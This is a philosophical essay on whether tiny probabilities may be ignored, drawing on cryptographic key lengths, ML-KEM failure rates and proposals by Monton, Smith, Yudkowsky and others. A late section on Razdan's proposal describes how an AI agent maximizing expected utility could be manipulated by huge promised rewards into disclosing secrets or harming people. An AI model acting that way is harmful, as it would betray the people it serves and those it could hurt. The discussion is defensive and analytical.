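Another way to judge a security level is by the energy an attack would take. Thomé and his colleagues had spent about half a million kilowatt-hours factoring a 768-bit number of the kind used in RSA, a public-key system that an attacker can break by finding the prime factors of a large number. This was enough to bring two Olympic swimming pools to the boil. Lenstra, Kleinjung and Thomé, in *Universal security*, a half-joking note from 2013, extended the comparison to larger bodies of water:

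| Water brought to the boil | Key length an attacker could search |
|---|---|
| One Olympic pool | 65 bits |
| A day's rain in the Netherlands | 80 bits |
| Lake Geneva | 90 bits |
| All the water on Earth | 114 bits |

Breaking AES-128 would take 16,000 times as much energy as boiling all the water on Earth. A government could afford to break an 80-bit key, which would take about 8 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what a large nuclear reactor generates in a year.

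These figures describe the computers of the time, and better ones use less energy. The theoretical minimum for erasing one bit of information at room temperature is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A computer that used only that much energy to test each key could search every 128-bit key with about 1% of the world's yearly electricity. Real computers need far more because each test takes thousands of steps. The energy required is therefore a good reason to expect that nobody will search 2^128 keys soon, but it does not show that 128 bits will always be the right cutoff.

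### Hardware faults as a yardstick

Cryptographers also must decide how much error to accept from their own algorithms. Making an RSA key requires large prime numbers, which computers usually find with a test that can be wrong. In the Miller–Rabin test, the computer picks a random number and uses it in a calculation that every prime passes. A number that is not prime passes with a probability of at most 1/4. The probability that it passes k rounds, each with a fresh random choice, is at most 4^-k, which is 2^-80 for 40 rounds and 2^-128 for 64.

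Other methods prove that a number is prime, but they take longer. The usual defence of the quick test is that hardware makes mistakes too. If a computer suffers an unnoticed fault once in a thousand years of running, the chance of a fault during a one-second calculation is about 2^-35. Even a flawless proof would leave that risk, so using one instead of a test whose chance of error is 2^-80 would make almost no difference.

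This is a better argument than Buffon's comparison with the fear of death. A fault and a wrong test result can each produce a defective key, and the user cares only about their combined probability. However, the argument does not justify 2^-80 specifically, because 2^-50 would do nearly as well with this computer.

A University of Tartu teaching page, MathWiki's *The negligible the noticeable and the overwhelming*, suggests 2^-90 as a practical threshold for algorithms that sometimes fail, because a meteorite is more likely to demolish the building during the computation. Even if meteorites demolished a given building only once in a billion years, the chance in any one second would be about 40 billion times 2^-90. So low a threshold is attractive because it takes little computation to reach. Each repetition of the algorithm multiplies the failure probability by the same small factor.

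The probability of a hardware fault is not a sound basis for choosing the length of a secret key, because faults occur at random, whereas an attacker keeps guessing until he succeeds. At 10^18 guesses a second, he would try every 50-bit key in about a millisecond.

### Decryption failures in ML-KEM

A large quantum computer could break RSA, so NIST has standardized replacements. One of them, ML-KEM, lets two people agree on a secret key over a public channel. Alice publishes one key and keeps a matching one private. Bob uses the published key to create a shared secret and sends it to her in encrypted form. Its security relies on the difficulty of solving large systems of equations that contain small random errors. Very occasionally these errors add up so that Alice recovers the wrong secret. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024), also known as FIPS 203,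 gives the probability for each version:

| Version | Failure probability | Decimal value | Intended to be as hard to break as |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 2^-138.8 | 1.6 × 10^-42 | AES-128 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 2^-164.8 | 2.5 × 10^-50 | AES-192 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 2^-174.8 | 2.4 × 10^-53 | AES-256 |

If ten billion people each set up a thousand keys a second for a century, they would create about 3 × 10^22 keys. With ML-KEM-512, the chance of even one accidental failure would be about 5 × 10^-20. CRYPTREC (2026), a Japanese project that evaluates cryptography for the government, calls these failure rates negligible and operationally safe.

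An accidental failure would do little harm, because Alice and Bob could try again. The designers aimed for a failure rate much lower than ordinary reliability requires because each failure reveals a little about Alice's private key, and an attacker can search for messages that are more likely than average to fail. NIST's figures apply to honestly generated messages, so they do not by themselves rule out such an attack.

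The figures also depend on the assumption that certain scrambling functions behave as if they were random. In computer-checked proofs, Barbosa, Kannwischer and colleagues showed only that the failure rate is at most 2^-80 for ML-KEM-768 and 2^-95 for ML-KEM-1024. The true rates are probably far lower. But if the rate for ML-KEM-768 were as high as 2^-80, the chance of at least one failure among those 3 × 10^22 keys would be about 3%.

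### NIST's requirements as of 2026

NIST has raised its minimum security strength as computers have improved. According to *NIST Security Strength Time Frames* (2012), the agency accepted 80-bit security through 2010, discouraged it for the next three years, and disallowed it from 2014. The minimum is now 112 bits and will rise to 128 bits in 2031 under the current guidelines, Barker's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2020).

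NIST is revising this plan because of quantum computers. The draft *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024) keeps the 2031 date for ciphers such as AES. For older public-key systems such as RSA, it would allow 112-bit security to continue after 2030, with a warning about the risk, so that organizations can move straight to quantum-resistant systems instead of upgrading twice. In March 2026, Regenscheid (2026) presented NIST's proposal to disallow the older systems altogether after 2035. The security company Encryption Consulting reports that NIST had not finalized that timetable by mid-2026.

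AES-128 stays on the approved list. The best general quantum method for searching its keys needs about 2^64 steps, most of which must run one after another. At a microsecond per step, one machine would need nearly 600,000 years.

In a draft of the next edition of the key-management guidelines, Barker and Barker (2025) explain that better attacks and the prospect of quantum computers have cast doubt on using a single number to compare different kinds of system. They add five categories, each defined by a reference task. For example, breaking a system in the first category must be at least as hard as searching for an AES-128 key.

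### Why these cutoffs have the best foundation

A cipher's designer can make an attack less likely to succeed with little extra computation. AES encrypts data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key, so the longer key takes about 40% more work and divides the chance of a successful guess by about 3 × 10^38. Aircraft manufacturers cannot reduce the chance of engine failure by a comparable factor, however much they spend.

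The designer can often also limit the number of attempts. A thief has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a four-digit bank card code with one guess, the same as Buffon's cutoff. This is tolerable because the card locks after three wrong attempts, so his total chance is 3 in 10,000. Where nothing stops an attacker from guessing, the number of guesses is still limited by his computers and electricity, and people can estimate that limit.

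NIST's cutoff also changes for a more relevant reason than Buffon's, which varies with public health. NIST's cutoff shrinks when attackers can make more guesses, and more guesses make a given key less safe.

A cryptographer also does not have to treat the remaining probability as zero. Suppose losing one key would destroy a year of the world's economic output, worth about $100 trillion. If an attacker made 10^18 guesses a second against a 128-bit key, the expected loss would be about $10 a year. Ordinary expected utility theory gives her no reason to worry about a loss that small, so her practice is not evidence for Nicolausian discounting.

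Pascal can't make the mugger's promise less likely to be true, as a cryptographer can make a key harder to guess by adding bits. He also has no list of equally likely possibilities from which to calculate the promise's probability. The mugger can raise the stakes after hearing Pascal's figure, whereas the harm from a stolen key is limited by what the key protects. Natural hazards fall between these two cases. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but lowering that rate would require spacecraft to deflect them.

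### Bad keys and undiscovered shortcuts

A figure such as 2^-128 is correct only if the computer chooses every key with equal probability. Between 2006 and 2008, a programming mistake in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, left many users with keys drawn from only 32,768 possibilities for each type of key and machine. The keys were still the usual length, but an attacker could quickly try every possibility. Barker and Barker warn that people often break the rules for generating and handling keys.

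People also combine strong parts with weak ones. Lenstra and colleagues mention practitioners who used 256-bit AES with 512-bit RSA and thought the whole system had 256-bit security. Researchers had factored a 512-bit RSA number in 1999, after about four months of work on many computers. NIST cautions that even an implementation that follows the ML-KEM standard may be insecure.

The security level is also based on the assumption that the attacker has no shortcut. Nobody has proved this for AES, RSA or ML-KEM. NIST describes the problem behind ML-KEM as one of "presumed hardness" and will review the standard every five years.

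Such presumptions sometimes turn out to be wrong. NIST was still considering SIKE, another candidate to replace RSA, in 2022 when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found a mathematical shortcut that broke the version meant to match AES-128's security in about an hour on a single processor core. If a cryptographer puts the chance of someone finding a comparable shortcut for AES this year at even one in a million, that is about ten million times more likely than a successful search by the attacker who makes 10^18 guesses a second, and a longer key may not protect against such a shortcut.

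## Cutoffs that each agent chooses: Monton, Smith and others

Bradley Monton thinks Pascal should use a cutoff even though Pascal, unlike a cryptographer, cannot control the probabilities. Monton also thinks Pascal may choose the number himself, within limits.

### Monton's argument from having one life

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton warns that people who maximize expected utility can needlessly end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door", because they keep giving things up for gains they will almost certainly never receive. One life is too short for these gains and losses to average out. Monton therefore advises setting such tiny probabilities to zero.

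The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2023), in *Is St Petersburg really a paradox of infinity?*, supports Monton with a version of the St. Petersburg game that has a finite expected value. The prizes are the same as Cramer's but paid in days of fun, so each possible toss adds half a day to the expected prize. Pruss limits the number of tosses, and a player who reaches the limit without heads gets nothing. Suppose that a decade of torture is as bad as a million days of fun are good. Someone who maximizes expected utility would then accept the torture in order to play a game limited to slightly more than two million tosses, although the chance of winning at least eleven years of fun is only 1 in 4,096.

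The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Alan Hájek and Harris Nover use limited games of this kind to reach the opposite conclusion. They think the full game is worth any finite price, because it is better than every limited game and the limited games grow in value without bound. Their argument uses the same arithmetic as Pruss's, but they assume that each limited game is worth its expected value, which Pruss finds incredible when playing means enduring ten years of torture.

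### One in 2 quadrillion

Kosonen reports that Monton suggested a cutoff of 1 in 2 quadrillion, but gives no derivation. The figure is close to the probability of 51 heads in a row, which is 1 in 2.25 quadrillion. Someone thinking about coin tosses might naturally choose that cutoff, but this wouldn't explain why 51 heads should count as impossible when 41 heads (1 in 2.2 trillion) should not.

People live only once, which favours a much larger cutoff than Monton's. Suppose someone accepts one costly offer a day for 80 years, each with a 1 in a quadrillion chance of a vast reward. Monton's cutoff does not exclude any of these offers, but the probability that at least one pays off is about 1 in 34 billion. She almost certainly ends up as poor as someone with no cutoff. To avoid this, she would need a cutoff closer to the 1 in 29,000 that follows from Sotala's lifetime rule. In *Probabilities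 Small Enough To Ignore*, Sotala accepts that such a cutoff depends on how long the agent expects to live. He suggests that someone in constant danger should concentrate on surviving, while someone in a safe country might spend a little on long shots such as cryonics.

Monton's cutoff of 1 in 2 quadrillion fits the history of the whole species better than it fits one life. All the people who have ever lived have together lived about 10^15 days, so an event with that chance of happening to a person on any given day would have about a 39% chance of ever having happened to anybody.

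A very low cutoff has the advantage of hardly interfering with ordinary precautions. The essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* cites a one-in-a-million risk of death for every 500 miles of driving. A driver with Buffon's cutoff could ignore that risk on any journey shorter than 50,000 miles, so he would never fasten his seat belt. With Monton's cutoff, he could ignore it only on journeys of less than half a millimetre.

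He could still divide a long journey into half-millimetres and ignore the risk of each one. Monton answers that people should judge repeated decisions together, but he declines to explain how. The essay proposes adding up the risks and choosing a policy for the total, which for car crashes is about a 1 in 100 lifetime chance of death. One of its readers thinks a person can reach the same result while judging each journey separately. Someone who decides against wearing a seat belt today will probably do so again tomorrow, so today's decision also affects the risk on later days.

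Monton also suggests letting the weight of an outcome fall smoothly to zero as its probability approaches the cutoff. For example, an agent could subtract the cutoff from every larger probability. A probability of twice the cutoff would then get half its normal weight, and a probability of 100 times the cutoff would get 99%. This removes the sudden jump for prizes of moderate size, but it does not stop a mugger who can promise anything. If Pascal's credence is 0.1% above the cutoff, the mugger can make up for the lost weight by promising a prize about a thousand times larger.

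Kosonen makes a related objection. Suppose the cutoff is just below 1 in 2 quadrillion and utility has no upper bound. Then for any sure gain, a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of some larger finite prize is still better. Preferring that chance seems no less fanatical than preferring a slightly smaller one. Kosonen allows that a vague cutoff might make the problem less serious.

### What "within reason" could exclude

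According to Kosonen, Monton thinks the cutoff is subjective within reason, so no single number is right for everybody. The view would have no content if it allowed every number. A cutoff of 1 in 50 is surely too high, because someone who used it would ignore their lifetime risk of dying in a car crash, even after adding up every journey. By Monton's own argument, a cutoff is too low if the people who use it still almost certainly ruin themselves.

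The second test rules out a cutoff of 1 in 2 quadrillion for anyone who often hears offers with slightly better odds. Monton could reply that nobody hears such offers every day. But then the right cutoff depends on what offers people are likely to receive, and they would have to estimate that before choosing a cutoff.

He could instead exclude only the numbers that almost everyone finds absurd. But intelligent people disagree widely about what is absurd. Buffon's cutoff, for instance, is 200 billion times larger than Monton's. The forum post *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* asks readers for their own threshold "and why". Being permitted to choose a threshold lets readers name a number, but it doesn't give them a reason to prefer that number to others.

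### Smith's argument from tolerance

Nicholas J. J. Smith (2014) claims in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* that rationality does not require people to consider outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. As Kosonen explains, Smith permits people to ignore such outcomes but does not require it, whereas Monton thinks that everyone should discount them. Smith can therefore refuse the mugger without calling someone who pays irrational.

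Smith compares making decisions to practical tasks such as measuring or machining, in which nobody can demand infinite precision. A carpenter who has to cut a board one metre long has done the job if the board is within a millimetre or so of that length. Smith thinks rational choice has a tolerance too, so that for every lottery in a decision problem, there is some probability below which the agent may ignore outcomes and still decide rationally. This cutoff can differ between agents, and between problems even for the same agent.

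Smith designed his method, which he calls Truncation, for the Pasadena game. The coin tosses are the same as in the St. Petersburg game, but if the first heads comes on toss k, the amount at stake is 2^k/k, which the player wins if k is odd and loses if k is even. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ...

The terms add up to about 0.69 in this order. The same terms add up to about 0.35 if one gain is followed by two losses each time, and other orders can give any total. Expected utility theory therefore assigns the game no definite value.

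A cutoff solves this because a finite list of numbers has the same sum in any order. The choice of cutoff hardly matters here, since Buffon's gives a sum of 0.73 and Monton's gives 0.68. The comparison with carpentry works well in this case because people with different tolerances get nearly the same result.

The comparison with a carpenter's tolerance works much less well for Pascal's mugger. The tolerance limits the error in the finished board. The corresponding error in a decision is the expected utility the agent leaves out, which is the ignored outcome's probability times its value. If Pascal ignores a 10^-16 chance of 10^18 happy days, he leaves out 100 happy days from a decision about a wallet worth one, like a carpenter accepting an error a hundred times the length of the board. If no prize could be worth more than a million happy days, ignoring the same chance would leave out at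 most a ten-billionth of a day, but then Pascal would keep his wallet even without a cutoff.

Smith's principle also guarantees only that each lottery has some cutoff. The mugger's offer has two outcomes, and a cutoff of 10^-17 satisfies the principle without excluding either. Pascal therefore needs a separate reason to choose a larger cutoff in order to refuse the mugger. The principle makes a difference by itself only when a lottery has infinitely many outcomes.

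Letting the cutoff vary from problem to problem can also make an agent's preferences cyclic. Suppose someone who values every coin equally has three options: a one-in-a-million chance of a billion coins, two coins for sure, and one coin for sure. With a cutoff below one in a million, she prefers the gamble to two coins. She also prefers two coins to one. But if she then uses a cutoff above one in a million to compare the gamble with one coin, she ignores the chance of winning and prefers the coin.

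Monton avoids this particular circle of preferences by having each agent choose a single cutoff. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any procedure for deciding which outcomes to ignore still leads either to circular preferences or to choices as fanatical as those of the standard theory. The agent needs such a procedure because some lotteries consist entirely of improbable outcomes, none of which a sensible person would ignore. Cibinel also argues that letting the cutoff vary with the context does not help.

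### A threshold for moral consideration

Some philosophers base a number on judgements about what people owe to others. In *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* (2023), Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that people have a duty to give moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and they count 1 in 1,000 as non-negligible. They reason from the ordinary ethics of risk, which holds that people should consider a serious harm they might do to someone even if it is unlikely. Sebo applies this approach to a wide range of beings in *The Moral Circle* (2025).

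Unlike Monton's threshold, this one marks a probability high enough that people must pay attention. Someone can accept it without believing that they may ignore a chance of 1 in 2,000, which makes it easier to defend. People already act on dangers of about this size, such as the workplace cancer risks that OSHA regulates, and giving a being some consideration requires much less of them than treating it as certainly conscious.

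The number of systems can still affect what people should do. If a company runs a million copies of one model, probably either all of them are conscious or none are. There would then be about a 1 in 1,000 chance that a million beings are conscious, which deserves more attention than the same chance that one is.

### Whether choice answers the charge of arbitrariness

An advocate of personal cutoffs can answer Nicolaus Bernoulli's complaint about 1/99 and 1/100 by denying that either number is correct for everyone. This reply is fair but limited. A country needs some voting age, and 18 is a reasonable choice even though 18 years and one month would work equally well. Having some cutoff can also matter more than having the right one. A reader of *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* recalled believing as a child that accidentally breaking an atom would cause a nuclear explosion. If the child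 hadn't ignored that possibility, they would have put a great deal of effort into not moving.

A convention like the voting age is tolerable because a small change in it has small effects. But when the prizes have no limit, a small change in a cutoff can have large effects. If Pascal's credence lies between two equally reasonable cutoffs, he keeps his wallet under the higher one but must give up everything he owns for a large enough promise under the lower one. Anyone who calls the choice subjective concedes that the exact number is arbitrary, and the limits of the reasonable range still need to be justified.

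More careful versions of the rule also leave the cutoff unspecified. One of Pruss's readers imagined a prize drawn at random from all amounts between one cent and 10 billion dollars. Each amount has a probability of one in a trillion, so a simple cutoff of one in a million would exclude them all. Pruss replied by pointing to his earlier procedure (Pruss 2022), which lowers improbably high values to a ceiling and raises improbably low ones to a floor. With a one-in-a-million cutoff, this would change only prizes within about $10,000 of either end. Pruss calls the theory precise once someone supplies the "mysterious threshold".

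Defenders of personal cutoffs can also point out that many decision theorists allow rational people to differ in their attitudes to risk. One person may prefer $40 for sure to an even chance of $100, while another prefers the gamble. But risk aversion usually reduces the weight of an improbable gain without removing it. Someone who squares every probability treats one in a million as one in a trillion, and will still accept a one-in-a-million gamble if the prize is large enough.

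People can also discover their attitude to risk from everyday choices, such as how much insurance they buy. But two people with cutoffs of 1 in 2 quadrillion and 1 in 3 quadrillion might act alike all their lives. If nothing in their preferences distinguishes them before the mugger arrives, they can't choose their cutoffs by finding out what they already care about.

Another of Pruss's readers doubted that the rule makes sense. This reader held that calling A twice as valuable as B just means that a 50% chance of A is worth the same as B for certain, so nobody can call a prize vast and also give a tiny chance of it no weight. Pruss replied that people immediately judge that saving two drowning people is twice as valuable as saving one, but do not immediately judge that a 50% chance of saving two is as good as saving one for certain, so the two judgements seem to be different. This reply allows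 for a cutoff, but it equally allows for a mild aversion to risk.

### Deciding for other people

The case for personal choice is weakest when other people bear the consequences. Kosonen illustrates this with a dialogue in which Satan offers Pascal a coin toss every fifty years. If the coin ever lands heads, Satan will create an immense number of happy planets. Each time it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain until the next toss. The chance of getting heads even once in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex (1 followed by 10^100 zeros). Pascal accepts because the expected value is enormous. He could call this a matter of taste if he were risking only his own money, but everyone else on Earth could fairly ask why his taste should decide what happens to them.

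Every cutoff proposed so far would stop Pascal from accepting, so the choice between them matters more at less extreme probabilities. Suppose an official has to decide whether to buy sirens for a town below a dam that has a 1 in 50,000 chance of bursting this year. An official with Buffon's cutoff would ignore the danger, while one with Daniel Bernoulli's would give it full weight. The residents have no reason to let their protection depend on which of the two got the job. A doctor can ask a patient what risks he is willing to take, but the official makes one decision for the whole town and cannot apply each resident's own cutoff.

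Officials also make many more decisions than private individuals, so the long-run argument is relevant again. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that when people consider a series of moral decisions together, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. Suppose a health ministry must choose 10,000 times between saving one life for sure and a 1% chance of saving 200. If it always gambles, it saves 20,000 lives on average instead of 10,000, and the chance that it saves fewer than 10,000 is below one in ten million. This is a good reason not to ignore a 1% chance, but it doesn't apply to a chance of 1 in 2 quadrillion, because the ministry would need to make quadrillions of decisions.

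Small risks to many people create another problem. In Kosonen's example, someone at a celebration fires a gun into the air, which briefly excites everyone in the crowd. If the crowd numbers 20,000 and the falling bullet has an 80% chance of hitting somebody, each person has a 1 in 25,000 chance of being hit. Under Buffon's cutoff, each of them can ignore the danger and welcome the shot, though it will probably injure someone. Monton's cutoff handles such cases much better. If all eight billion people each ran a separate risk just below it, the chance that anyone would be harmed would be about 1 in 250,000.

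People who choose their own cutoffs can also fail to protect one another. Kosonen imagines an asteroid approaching the Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it at a small cost. With 100,000 systems, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance, firing them all would succeed more than 99% of the time. But operators who adopt Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000 and consider only their own system would do nothing. If operators choose their own cutoffs, the Earth's survival depends on how many happen to choose one below 1 in 20,000.

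### Choosing a cutoff after hearing the offer

A cutoff that Pascal picks after hearing the mugger places no limit on what he may do. He can choose a number above 10^-16 to keep his wallet or one below it to hand the wallet over. Nicolaus Bernoulli's man did the same when he worked back to 1/32 from his unwillingness to pay 20 coins. Scientists face a similar temptation when they test a hypothesis, so many fix the standard of evidence before they see the data.

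Smith's version is especially open to this abuse because the cutoff may depend on the problem. A carpenter also sets the tolerance after learning what the job is, but he bases it on the board's purpose and sets it before measuring the piece he has cut. Pascal would need a comparable rule for deriving the cutoff from the kind of decision, without considering which option the cutoff favours.

Fixing a number in advance would constrain Pascal, but it would also give muggers a target. If his credence is 1 in 10 quadrillion, a mugger who knows that his cutoff is 1 in 2 quadrillion only has to raise that credence slightly more than fivefold, which a decent conjuring trick might do.

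## Cutoffs set by how reliable the agent's reasoning is

One proposal sets the cutoff at the smallest probability an agent can estimate reliably, which depends on her evidence and reasoning. For example, Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will keep his promise is 1 in 10 quadrillion, but he would struggle to explain why he did not say 1 in 2 quadrillion. If he cannot tell these credences apart, perhaps he should ignore both. This approach would give an agent a reason for choosing one cutoff over another, which Monton's appeal to personal choice does not.

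### Low chances and low credences

Hayley Clatterbuck's *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, written for the research organization Rethink Priorities, builds on the difference between chances and credences. In a well-run casino, a roulette wheel has a known 1 in 38 chance of stopping on 12. In an unfamiliar casino, a player may think the wheel is equally likely to be fair or to be rigged so that it always stops on black. Her credence in red is then half of 18/38, or about 24%, which partly reflects her ignorance of whether the wheel is rigged.

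Rethink Priorities defends rounding down low credences, such as Pascal's credence that the mugger will keep his promise, but leaves open whether to round down known chances. Even if this defence succeeds, the St. Petersburg game still has infinite expected value for a player who trusts that the coin is fair and the bank can pay.

The defence relies on the resolution of evidence, which is how far apart two probabilities must be before an agent can use the evidence to tell them apart. A weather forecaster may be able to distinguish a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. An agent may then treat nearby values alike, using 0.5 for 0.50001 and perhaps 0 for 0.00001.

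Monton gives an example in which a mugger offers Pascal a billion dollars for his wallet, but if Pascal refuses, another mugger might offer two billion. Pascal should refuse if the chance that a second mugger turns up and is honest is more than about half the chance that the first is honest. Nobody can compare such remote possibilities that precisely. Monton would ignore them all, partly because people should avoid life-changing decisions that a tiny change in the probabilities would reverse.

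How precisely an agent can estimate a probability depends on the subject as well as the probability's size. A lottery organizer knows precisely that a ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, while a historian may be unable to say whether a war next century is 10% or 20% likely. The defence therefore cannot supply one cutoff for all subjects. Some arbitrariness also remains within each subject, as Rethink Priorities admits, because someone still has to decide how uncertain a probability must be before an agent may round it.

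### A cutoff of about 5%

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum proposes a cutoff of around 5% for credences, because they cannot feel the difference between credences less than five percentage points apart. The cutoff does not apply to events with good statistical records, such as asteroid impacts. Faced with the mugger, the contributor would have to choose between 0% and 5%, and they choose 0%.

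People can calculate probabilities that they can't tell apart by feel. A woman who is 10% confident that her cousin entered her in a draw with 1,000 tickets should have a credence of 1 in 10,000 that she will win. She can work this out even if 1 in 10,000 feels the same to her as 1 in 100,000.

The proposal would also be dangerous in ordinary life. Someone who is 98% sure that a mushroom is edible would round up to certainty and eat it. Ord's 1 in 30 estimate for an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics is also a credence, so the rule would dismiss it even if no one divided the risk into hours.

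### Priors that no evidence could overcome

Another way to find the limit of an agent's reasoning is to identify the prior probability, or probability before any evidence, below which no possible experience would persuade her of a claim. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) imagines a mugger who promises to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars. The victim applies Hanson's penalty for claims to control so many lives, which gives the promise a prior probability of about one in a googolplex. He still refuses after the mugger tears open the sky. The chance that all his neurons rearranged themselves to fake the experience is greater than one in a googolplex, so no experience could make the promise credible.

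Yudkowsky estimates that a lifetime of experience could favour one hypothesis over another by at most 10^(10^26) to 1. He assumes a million bits of sensory data a second for a century, with at least a 1 in a trillion chance of error in each bit. These assumptions actually give a much lower limit, about 10^(4 × 10^16) to 1. Both limits are far below a googolplex, 10^(10^100).

Ordinary evidence easily overcomes tiny priors. Any particular sequence of 100 coin tosses has a probability of about 10^-30, yet someone who watches the tosses can be confident of the result. Yudkowsky gives a more extreme example, in which the universe will eventually contain 10^80 centuries of life. He puts the prior probability of being among the early humans whose actions affect all of it at about 10^-68. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, which a person's eyes supply in less than a millisecond.

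The limit on evidence is therefore useless as a practical cutoff. With Yudkowsky's figure as the cutoff, the St. Petersburg game would still be worth about 3 × 10^26, and Pascal would still give full weight to his 10^-16 credence in the mugger.

Yudkowsky also presents the victim's stubbornness as a defect. The same man would have to reject a simple physical theory that explained every observation of dark energy if it implied that humanity's descendants could create a googolplex of people. Yudkowsky thinks someone who sees very strong evidence for a claim she considered almost impossible should suspect her original probability was wrong. She reached that probability by fallible reasoning too, so the possibility of error is a reason to take the claim more seriously.

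### Razdan's cutoff for AI agents

Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail*, proposes a much higher cutoff to stop people from manipulating AI agents with enormous promises. An agent that maximizes expected utility may disclose secrets or harm someone if promised a large enough reward, even if the person promising it never has to deliver. Razdan would set the agent's cutoff no lower than the probability that its own reasoning has failed, whether through hardware faults, mistaken perception, corrupted software or deception by others. As an illustration, Razdan suggests that this probability is 10^-10 or less for a well-designed system. *Bounding the Long Tail* is a short preprint without experiments, and its online record now links to a version published through the engineering association IEEE.

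The argument is that if a hypothesis is less probable than a failure of the agent's reasoning, the failure will always be the better explanation of apparent evidence for the hypothesis. Razdan compares the cutoff to the edge of a black hole, because no evidence can bring back a hypothesis that falls below it.

A cutoff of 10^-10 does not fit this definition of failure. Unnoticed hardware faults may be that rare during a few seconds of calculation, but deception is far more common. If one in 1,000 messages to an agent is fraudulent, the agent's cutoff for decisions based on those messages should be at least 1 in 1,000. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks it reasonable to have about a 1% credence that he is dreaming or in some similarly radical illusion. If he adopted Razdan's rule, he could ignore his lifetime risk of dying in a car crash, which is also about 1%.

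Razdan answers the worry about ignoring disasters by saying that most catastrophic risks are far more probable than a failure of the agent's reasoning. That is plausible if the probability of such a failure is 1 in 10 billion, but not if it is 1 in 1,000. Razdan adds that specialists can analyse the remaining risks separately, using different cutoffs.

The rule also lets unreliable agents ignore more dangers than reliable agents can. A tired driver could dismiss risks that an alert driver must consider, although the tired driver has more reason to be careful.

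Greater reliability, however, can leave an agent vulnerable to the mugger again. Razdan recommends a lower cutoff for a group of independent agents, since a majority is much less likely to fail than any one member. If each of three agents has a 10^-10 chance of failure, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 × 10^-20. A single agent with Pascal's 10^-16 credence would ignore the mugger, but the group would have to consider his offer and would accept it if the promised reward were large enough.

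### Laplace's witness

An example from Laplace shows that Razdan's claim about evidence is not always true. Someone draws a number from an urn containing the numbers 1 to 1,000, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten reports that it was 79. The prior probability of 79 was 1 in 1,000, a hundred times smaller than the probability that the witness is wrong, so Razdan's argument implies that error is the better explanation of the report.

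But a witness with no reason to prefer 79 could have reported any of the other wrong numbers instead. The probabilities of the two ways to get this report are

79 drawn, true report: 1/1,000 × 9/10 = 9/10,000

another number drawn, false report of 79: 999/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/999 = 1/10,000

The report is therefore 90% likely to be true. The result would be the same with a trillion numbers in the urn.

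In general, for a hypothesis H, a failure F and some evidence E,

P(H | E) / P(F | E) = [P(H) / P(F)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | F)]

Razdan's argument uses the first ratio on the right, which compares how probable the hypothesis and the failure were before the evidence. The second ratio compares how well each predicts the evidence. A failure could explain almost any observation, so it usually gives each particular observation a low probability.

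An AI agent faces the same situation when it opens a file containing a random 128-bit key. Before reading the file, it should give each possible key a probability of about 3 × 10^-39. Afterwards it should be almost certain of the key, even if it has a 10^-10 chance of misreading it. If no evidence could raise a hypothesis's probability from below 10^-10, the agent could never learn the key.

Razdan's claim comes closer to the truth when an error or a lie would tend to produce this very report. Laplace considered several such cases, all with a witness who is truthful nine times in ten:

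| Report | Prior probability | Chance that a false report takes this form | Probability that the report is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number 79 out of 1,000, no motive to choose it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 999 | 90% |
| Number 79 out of 1,000, with a motive to choose it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9 | 7.5% |
| The one white ball among 999 black ones | 1 in 1,000 | Certain | 0.9% |
| The one white ball among 999,999 black ones | 1 in a million | Certain | 0.0009% |

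A witness who misreports a black ball can only say it is white, so a report of white raises the probability of a white ball by a factor of about nine at most. If a white ball was much less probable than an error before the report, it still is afterwards.

The mugger resembles the witness with a motive, because a liar who wants a wallet has every reason to promise a great deal. Laplace used this idea against Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness is worth any sacrifice. He compared a promise of N happy lives to a report that someone drew the highest of N numbers, from a witness who chooses that number half the time when lying. If q is the probability that the witness lies, then for large N the report is true with a probability of about

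2(1 − q) / (qN)

Multiplying this probability by the N lives promised gives an expected gain of 2(1 − q)/q, which does not grow with N. For a witness who lies one time in ten (q = 0.1), the limit is 18 lives.

This protects Pascal without a cutoff. However, Laplace assumes that every number in the urn is equally probable, so the prior probability of the highest number is already 1/N. People will not accept that assumption if they think that a being able to grant a million lives could probably grant a billion just as easily.

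An agent may need to act on the hypothesis even when failure remains the more likely explanation. Suppose a building has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fire on any day, and its alarm goes off by mistake once in 1,000 days. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a fire is only about 1%, but the people inside should still leave, because leaving takes a few minutes and ignoring a real fire could kill them.

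### How a flawed estimate can raise the probability

An agent who doubts her reasoning also has to doubt the calculations that tell her a danger is remote. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a scientific report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

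P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at 10^-9, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. If the argument is flawed, suppose the catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-6

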